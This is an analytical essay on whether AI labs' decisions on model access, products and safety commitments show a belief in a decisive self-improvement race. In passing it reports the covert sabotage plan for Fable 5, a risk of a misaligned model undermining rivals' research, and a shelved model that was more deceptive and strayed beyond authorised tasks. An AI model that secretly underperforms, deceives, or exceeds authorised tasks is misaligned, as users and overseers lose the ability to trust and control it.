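On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to 12 founding members of the Project Glasswing programme and to about 40 other organisations that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling commercially. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that the limited release would let defenders strengthen their code before more models with such abilities arrived.

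A lab protecting its research lead would also have withheld the model, but it would have chosen different partners. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, lists Google and Microsoft among the founding members. Google owns one of Anthropic's closest rivals, and Mythos Preview was useful for much more than security. It solved 93.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic may have restricted its partners to security work, but a lab that thought this model could decide the race would be unlikely to rely on Google to obey that restriction.

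A shortage of chips may have made the decision easier. Anthropic charged partners five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. When Anthropic later sold a model of the same class to everyone, it struggled to meet demand.

That happened only nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Both later became unavailable for a time. US export controls caused the interruption to Mythos 5, so it is not evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

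Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price for the current pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. The public can therefore buy nearly all of Mythos 5.2's research ability, the ability Anthropic would most want to keep to itself if it were protecting its lead.

### Fable 5's limits on AI development

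Anthropic did try to withhold one kind of research help. When it released Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Users would not know when this happened. In the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

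AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs had used safety as an excuse for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had wanted to release the model quickly.

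But Anthropic kept the limits themselves. Under the revised policy in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user, while the programming interface blocks the request by default and gives a reason. Anthropic said it was concerned that it might speed up other developers whose AI would be just as dangerous but might have worse safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interpreted this as a worry that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

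Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab that wanted to slow self-improvement would instead stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that "by definition" the frontier would not advance. Howard is right that Anthropic's policy favours Anthropic. But his alternative would not stop progress, because another lab could use the best model to build a better one even if Anthropic did not, as in Whitfill's argument about fast followers.

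The Fable 5 limits fit the prediction for a decisive race better than Anthropic's other decisions about access to its models. They target the help a rival would need to catch up, while Anthropic's own researchers can still use the model for the same work. But if revenue is proportional to traffic, the limits cost Anthropic only about $20 million a year, or 0.03 per cent of $68 billion. They therefore show that Anthropic would rather not help its rivals build models, but not that it would give up much money to avoid doing so.

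Anthropic also expected rival labs to go on using Fable 5. In the system card, it considers the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other well-funded AI developers, and says this risk arises because the model is on general sale.

It is unclear whether the limits still apply. Anthropic's descriptions of the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 mention biology and cybersecurity but not frontier AI development. On its product page, Anthropic also recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, including experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

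### How long labs keep models to themselves

In 2025 many researchers expected much more secrecy than this. Of the 25 interviewees described earlier, 17 thought labs would increasingly keep their best research systems internal. They disagreed more about what labs would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep it internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

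Participants in 12 interviews said that releasing such a model would help competitors. Participants in ten said that the compute would be worth more for research than for serving customers. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab would be foolish to rent that compute to a customer for $300,000. The main reason for releasing one, given in ten interviews, was that labs need revenue and have to keep impressing their investors. A start-up founder pointed out that holding a model back is expensive for a lab that needs to raise another $20 billion every year.

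So far, labs have mostly acted on the financial argument. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, but its delay for GPT-6 Astra seems to have been much shorter. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rises from roughly $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that staff got GPT-6 Astra in late July. OpenAI had released it by 6 September, so the delay would have been about six weeks. Even if AI had already doubled the pace of research, six weeks would produce only three months of progress at the old pace.

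These delays cover only models that labs eventually released, so they would not include a model that a lab never intends to sell. One interviewee expected labs to train a large model, keep it secret and sell smaller models distilled from it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, which rules out one being a smaller model distilled from the other, but it could still have a larger secret model.

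### Selling models to competitors

Labs forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but they have been inconsistent about whether to sell to competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access for breaking its terms. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for safety tests and model comparisons.

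By February 2026, however, some rivals were using Anthropic's models, Amodei told Patel. A lab that expected research productivity to decide the race should have treated this as an emergency. Anthropic could have refused to serve any company that trains large models, though it would have lost some revenue and needed a lot of effort to catch customers who hid behind other firms.

Anthropic has worked harder to stop distillation. It has publicly accused three Chinese labs of it and given Fable 5 safeguards that detect attempts. OpenAI and Google also ban the use of their models' output to train competitors. A lab might take these measures because it believes self-improving AI will decide the race, or because it doesn't want customers to copy its product, as any business might. A lab that expected rivals to match each advance within months would have the strongest commercial reason to prevent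 copying, which would be the main threat to its profits.

Anthropic also relies on rivals to sell its models. Nearly half of its revenue now comes through their cloud marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google sells Claude beside its own Gemini models and manages part of the service. This arrangement brings in customers quickly, but it also gives Google a close view of what they want and how much they will pay.

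### Chips and shares

Several companies that develop their own frontier models also sell computing power to rivals. This is harder to reconcile with a belief that self-improving AI will decide the race, because it gives competitors the input they need most.

| Seller | Rival that buys its computing power | Stake in that rival |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% |
| Google | OpenAI, since 2025 | — |
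| Google | Meta, since 2025 | — |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Anthropic | — |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Google | — |

Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop their own models, have similar arrangements. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) calculates that Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8 per cent by converting its remaining loans into shares. Amazon also signed a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI in November 2025. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring. It then joined Google, Nvidia and four other suppliers in agreeing to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering.

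Supplying Anthropic could reduce Google's own chance of winning the race. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gets $10 trillion, and that Google's chips raise Anthropic's chance of winning by one percentage point and lower Google's by half a point. Google's expected winnings would fall by $50 billion and its stake in Anthropic would gain $13.7 billion, a net loss of about $36 billion. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion under the contract described earlier. If 30 per cent of that is profit, Google would earn about $36 billion, which would offset the loss.

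If Google believed in such a prize, it should therefore sell only if its chips raised Anthropic's chances of winning by less than one percentage point. Google was one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and compute was scarce, so Anthropic probably couldn't have replaced the chips easily, and the effect was probably larger than that. If the prize were $1 trillion, Google would break even at ten points, and the sale would be much easier to justify. Google's willingness to sell is thus moderately good evidence that Alphabet's management does not expect one lab to take nearly everything. It is weaker evidence of what Google DeepMind's researchers expect, since they may have had no say in the sale.

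SpaceX's sales are less informative because the company has leased out capacity that xAI wasn't using. Still, a parent company that expected the race to end soon would try hard to use idle chips in its own lab before renting them to a competitor.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are easiest to understand as hedges. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, points out that both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI. Google owns Google DeepMind, and its stake means it would also gain if Anthropic won. A company might hedge this way because it expects a single winner but can't tell who it will be, or because it expects several and wants a share of their profits. The stake is mainly evidence that Google isn't sure of winning by itself.

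Google's stake is also a small hedge. If Anthropic won everything, Google would receive only about a seventh of what it would have gained by winning itself. Google's and Amazon's stakes are as large as they are largely because both companies invested early, when Anthropic was cheap. Amazon's loans from 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with the $83 that the public paid. Amazon could have made and kept that investment without believing in a decisive race. Google's agreement to put another $10 billion into Anthropic at the time of the share sale is better evidence of what it thinks now, because it already had plenty of exposure and a lab of its own to fund.

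These partners' new shares carry no votes, so Google can't use them to slow Anthropic down or direct its research. This makes a rival's money fairly safe for Anthropic to accept, but relying on a rival's chips is riskier. The contract runs until 2033, but Google could stop delivering compute and pay the damages if it ever concluded that winning the race was worth trillions. Anthropic has reduced this danger by also buying compute from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, though each also develops or owns competing AI.

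## The range of products

Critics of OpenAI argue that a company a few years away from automating all research would not be making video apps, selling advertising, taking a cut of people's shopping or designing a speaker. Such products use chips and engineers that could be speeding up research, and they usually take years to pay off. If OpenAI's forecast is right, most of that payoff would come after takeoff. By then, its automated researchers would be worth far more than a product like the speaker, and they could presumably design a better version of it.

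In October 2025 Altman answered this complaint about the Sora video app by saying that almost all of OpenAI's research effort was going into general AI, and that he hoped products like Sora would help pay for compute.

### OpenAI's launches and closures

Rumage (2026), in *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, lists most of the projects in this table.

| Start | OpenAI project | What happened next |
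|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | New robotics programme | About 100 people were teaching a robotic arm household tasks a year later |
| May 2025 | Devices designed with Jony Ive, formerly of Apple | First product planned for early 2027 |
| September 2025 | Instant Checkout, for buying goods inside ChatGPT | Closed after six months |
| September 2025 | Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos | App closed in April 2026 |
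| September 2025 | Jobs platform (announced) | Launch planned for mid-2026 |
| October 2025 | Atlas, a web browser | Closed in August 2026; functions moved into ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | "Adult mode" for ChatGPT (announced) | Paused indefinitely in spring 2026 |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health, which reads users' medical records | Still active in April 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Grew quickly |
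| April 2026 | Purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show | Kept, with a promise of editorial independence |

OpenAI began to cut back after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025 and Altman declared a "code red". That December, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap called this "a way of forcing company focus" at a company "doing a bazillion things" (Fortune, 2025).

In March 2026, OpenAI explicitly decided to drop side projects. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing what to cut. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) reported that the company would concentrate on coding and business customers.

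OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March. It also dropped its plans to put video generation into ChatGPT, according to Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026). OpenAI lost Disney as a partner, which had agreed to license its characters for the app and take a $1 billion stake in the company, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson linked the closure to focus and growing demand for compute. Sora's research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world to help build robots.

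Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) pointed out that Simo announced the purchase of TBPN only weeks after warning about side quests. The talk show does nothing to speed up research, but its staff report to OpenAI's head of global affairs, so the purchase looks more like public relations spending than a new line of business.

The closure of Atlas is a weaker sign of retreat than that of Sora. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the browser's ability to carry out tasks on websites was moving to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Bonifacic (2026) argued in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* that OpenAI had changed its strategy without giving up on browsers.

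### Claude Code and Anthropic's narrower range

Anthropic has no video app, advertising business or consumer device. Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool Claude Code, told Fortune (2026), "We're an enterprise AI company," and said the company's consumer products were not its focus.

Claude Code began as Cherny's side project in an experimental division of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that engineers across the company used it for months, and that its popularity surprised Amodei so much that he asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it. Amodei told Patel that he had encouraged staff to experiment with coding models because they had become good enough to speed up Anthropic's research. When he saw how quickly the tool was spreading inside the company, he suggested selling it. Anthropic released it in February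 2025.

A lab expecting a decisive race should want this kind of product because it brings in money and speeds up research. Customers also help improve it. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* notes that the tool lets Anthropic see how its models behave in real use, which it can't fully test in a laboratory.

Anthropic had a research tool that its own engineers loved, and it started selling it to the public within months. A lab that thought faster research would decide the race might have kept the tool to itself. If the product's success surprised Anthropic's leaders, they had not planned it from the beginning as a step towards self-improvement. Anthropic's narrow range of products also has an ordinary commercial explanation. ChatGPT already dominated the consumer market, and a lab known for safety naturally appealed to companies worried about security.

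The range of products at Google and Meta is even weaker evidence of their beliefs. Google had search, YouTube, Android and a cloud business before this race, and Meta had Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and virtual-reality headsets. Neither would close a profitable business just because its AI lab expected takeoff. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in the same month as Sora, but a company that sells advertising beside videos would do that regardless of what it expected from AI research.

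### Patel's argument from spreadsheets and slides

Patel made a sharper version of the critics' argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. His argument is about what labs train their models to do, so it applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

Labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for getting a checkable result. Some taught models to use a web browser, others to build financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use, because they learn on the job. Patel therefore argued that if models would soon learn this way too, the practice tasks were pointless, and if they would not, human-level AI was not close.

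He thought robotics showed the problem most clearly. With little training, a person can operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them, so the hardware is good enough. An AI that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Labs didn't have one, so somebody had to go into a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry. The data collectors in OpenAI's own robotics programme were doing similar work, teaching the arm to fold laundry and put bread in a toaster.

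One reply Patel considered was that labs need this clumsy training only to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it could then work out how to make AI learn properly. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. He added that labs would not be teaching their models to make slides if they were mainly trying to automate research, because an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills.

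The other reply was that it is more efficient to teach a skill once during training than to have every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a separate training process for each laboratory's slides, and then another for the next small task.

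At that time he expected human-level AI within a decade or two. He also doubted that the first lab to make progress on learning from experience would pull far ahead of its rivals, because using the new feature would show them how it worked. Until then, none of the advantages that should have compounded, such as user data, had kept any lab in front for long.

### Replies to the argument

The best answer to Patel's dilemma is that office skills can pay for themselves before they become obsolete. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training an AI to build financial models, and the skill then earns $200 million of profit a month. The lab recovers its money in five months, so it should do the training even if it expects a general learner in two years, and it can spend the profit on compute for research. So training on spreadsheets is evidence only that the lab doesn't expect a general learner within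 months.

This answer is weaker for robotics. A robot that folds laundry may take many years to earn back its development cost, so a lab that expected a general learner soon should wait and use the learner to develop the robot.

Varied practice might also make a model better at tasks it has never practised. Patel himself later pointed out that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models proved useful in many other fields. Making slides could help similarly, by teaching a model to plan a long task and check the result. However, if skills transferred very well, labs would not have needed separate environments for Excel and the browser.

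Another reply is that product teams use few of the people who could automate research, since an engineer who designs speakers may not be much help in training a language model. But Sora had its own research team, and Simo complained that "fragmentation has been slowing us down", so the side projects evidently slowed the main work.

Finally, the products hedge against a slow takeoff. Suppose some side products would be worth $20 billion if takeoff were slow and nothing if it were fast. A lab that was 80 per cent sure of a fast takeoff should be willing to spend up to $4 billion on them, and a lab that gave it a 10 per cent chance up to $18 billion. If the products cost $1 billion, both labs would build them, and an observer could not tell from the products which lab thought a fast takeoff was likely.

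### Why Patel changed his mind

On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) predicted much faster AI progress than he had before in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

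Part of his evidence came from inside the labs. After three months embedded at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

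AI's progress in mathematics influenced Patel even more. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Yet AI had shown little ability to ask deep new questions. Patel argued that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts, but an AI lab mostly wants more efficient ways to train models, and it can test whether they work.

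In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued that an AI good at the narrow job of AI research could make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be far more general. This is close to the reply he had found implausible 11 months earlier. He had not concluded that models could now learn on the job. He still said that they were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor.

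Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in other fields. If so, automated researchers could improve much of a model's training without anyone writing exercises for consultants. But the finding doesn't cover the later stage in which models practise office work.

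Patel's new position greatly weakens his old inference. Labs were training models on spreadsheets in 2025, and AI still sped up their research in 2026. A sceptic who judged by the spreadsheet training would have been misled about how soon that would happen.

### How much the side products cost

One of the Wall Street Journal's sources said Sora was losing $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to spending on compute in 2026. IBTimes UK reproduced an unsourced social media post that put the cost at $10 million to $15 million a day, which would be 7 to 11 per cent of that commitment. By the Journal's figure, Sora was a cheap experiment, even if it used chips that OpenAI badly needed for its next model.

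OpenAI's device team is also small. According to Rumage, The Information counted 200 engineers on it, about 4 per cent of the 4,500 employees OpenAI had in March 2026. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, the team would cost about $260 million a year.

Buying Ive's start-up, io, was much more expensive. OpenAI paid $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), and paid mostly in its own shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at the time, so the price was about 2 per cent of the company. Someone who saw a one-in-four chance of OpenAI winning a $40 trillion prize would have valued those shares at more than $200 billion, which is more than any speaker is worth. The purchase is therefore the best evidence in the critics' favour, although it dates from May 2025, and Altman, who owned no direct stake, was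 not giving up shares of his own.

OpenAI's advertising reached annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported the higher figure after the Cyber Monday sales, though that may have been a seasonal peak. Even $3 billion is only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and less than $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. But a lab that expected a fast takeoff would also welcome revenue that grew so fast, so advertising is poor evidence that OpenAI expects a slow one.

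### Whether the range has narrowed

OpenAI offers fewer separate products than it did at the end of 2025, but the timing fits competition better than a growing belief in self-improvement. When Altman announced the goal of a fully automated researcher in October 2025, the company was still adding products. It had launched Sora in September and launched Atlas that month. It cut back five months later, when Anthropic was winning business customers, and its executives cited rivals, quality and compute as their reasons.

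A belief in self-improving AI may still have played a part. Coding tools are popular with customers and useful for automating research, so a lab would have chosen to focus on them whether it wanted revenue or self-improving AI. OpenAI's new priorities are therefore not evidence for one motive over the other.

The cuts were also smaller than the list of closures suggests. OpenAI merged ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop app, and the Financial Times reported that the redesign would steer users towards partners such as Canva and Booking.com, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. OpenAI also kept working on hardware. In February 2026 it was developing a speaker and a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI’s first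 Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) reported that the speaker was still planned in July, now with parts that move by themselves.

Anthropic's range of products has widened slightly as its claims about self-improving AI have grown. It followed Claude Code with Cowork, a similar tool for office workers who don't write software. Cowork should bring in more money, but it does less than Claude Code to speed up AI research.

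## Safety commitments and calls to slow down

A lab that believes self-improving AI will decide the race has a good reason to want everyone to slow down. Fast self-improvement leaves only a few months to find out whether a new model is safe before that model helps to build the next one. But the same belief also gives the lab a strong reason not to slow down alone, because it could lose the race.

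The formula in Gan's racing model gives a rough estimate of how much a lab reduces its chance of winning by pausing alone. Three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one pauses and finishes six months late while the others continue, its chance falls to 24 per cent at the baseline contest strength, or to about 0.1 per cent if the contest is so strong that the first to finish almost always wins (κ = 1). If all three pause together, each still has a one-in-three chance.

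### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

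A lab might make this promise if it expected a decisive race and cared more about how the race ended than about who won. Gan's model suggests the promise could matter a lot. With two racing labs instead of three, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into research instead of 50. The takeoff period lasts about 28 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 per cent. Each lab has more reason to hold back because it has one fewer rival to beat and its own research causes half of the shared danger instead of a third. However, in the model every lab has the same compute, whereas a lab that OpenAI was assisting could presumably use OpenAI's chips.

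The two-year part of the trigger may already be met. In February, Amodei guessed that there were roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a lab's human researchers in 2027. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The rival also has to be ahead, and OpenAI can cite its target of a fully automated researcher by March 2028 as a reason to think it is not behind.

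The promise was easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no commercial product. Keeping it today could mean letting a competitor use $730 billion of contracted compute. That would also be hard to explain to investors. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

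The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company has stopped emphasising this clause. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise to assist a rival, but he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI could do that without leaving the race. The wording may be softer because OpenAI expects several labs to reach AGI at about the same time, or because it now has shareholders.

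### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety rules in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, and these conditions apply only if it chooses to do so.

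The reasoning behind the clause is sound for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company adds little danger by selling a similar one. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second lab with poor safeguards adds its own risk of disaster.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule for models that reach a level called Critical, which require safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The rule covers self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks. In the 2025 version, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lab that expected self-improvement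 to decide the race would be especially reluctant to stop then, so whether OpenAI followed the rule would be a good test of what it believes. OpenAI may rewrite the rule before then. In August 2026 the company called its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

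Anthropic started with a stronger promise and has retreated further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In October 2024 it added an exception much like the one OpenAI later adopted. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

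In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's decision to drop the promise is consistent with a belief that the race will be decisive. A lab that thought a few months' delay would do no lasting harm could have kept it. But Anthropic also had ordinary commercial reasons to drop it, since customers leave when its models fall behind.

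The new condition is reasonable for a lab that is clearly ahead, because a lab with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be in front. In a close race, though, every lab can honestly say it is not the leader, so none has to delay. OpenAI's Charter commits it to helping a rival only when that rival is ahead. If Anthropic pulled clearly ahead and both companies kept their word, OpenAI would help Anthropic, and Anthropic would have time to be careful. Neither company has to help or delay while they keep trading the lead.

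Anthropic also kept developing models after it determined in November that its research had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It sold shares to the public eight days after that determination.

### Calls for a common slowdown

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow its work, or stop for a while, if the other leading labs did the same and systems existed to check that they had really stopped. This is a weak conditional commitment, because Anthropic is predicting its own behaviour rather than promising it.

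The conditions would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each to verify that the others had complied. The labs would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark point out in the essay that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. They add that governments took decades to develop ways to verify arms treaties, and "we don't have that long". Until someone builds such a system for AI, the offer commits Anthropic only to studying verification, bringing policymakers and other AI companies together to discuss it, and publishing the results.

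Favaro and Clark agree that one lab could pause immediately. They think this would achieve much less, because it would change who is ahead without giving the world a way to decide what to do next.

About a week later, Altman and Pachocki published a post calling for an organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also repeated OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher in the post.

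Anthropic's amended prospectus comes closer to a promise to hold back alone, as it says the company intends to keep meaningful human oversight over the design of frontier models. Keeping people involved could slow research a lot. By Amdahl's law, if people kept a tenth of the work and did it at the old pace, research could never go more than ten times as fast as before, and a rival with no such rule could overtake Anthropic. But the slowdown would be small if oversight meant only a quick approval at the end, and Anthropic has not said how much human involvement it would count as meaningful.

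Critics who want an international ban on superintelligence argue that the companies give up nothing by making these statements. They say the language is deliberately vague, to reassure worried employees and politicians while letting investors expect faster development. They note that neither company changed what it was building. When CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, he first said "we're going to keep building it", but then talked about easing off the accelerator.

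Calls to slow down are easy to make, as critics say, though they could still be sincere. A lab that expected a decisive race and feared how it would end would offer to stop only if everyone else did. It might also want the option to pause later without wanting to pause now. But a lab with no such beliefs could make the same offer for good publicity, so these offers provide almost no evidence of what the labs believe.

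The leading labs also have a selfish reason to favor a pause by all labs, since it would preserve their lead.

### What the labs have given up

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its own research without waiting for its rivals. It said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited a separate incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.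 OpenAI had also stopped its largest reinforcement learning run, and eWeek reported that it gave no date for resuming.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up research time for safety. It delayed development itself, as its framework required, though no rival had to do the same. A lab that thought every month might decide the race would have been very reluctant to accept such a delay. But OpenAI could use the idle chips for other research or for customers, and it released GPT-6 Astra within a month of the announcement. Pachocki also told reporters that he felt urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He evidently expected others to catch up in this area, which casts some doubt on a lasting lead.

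OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

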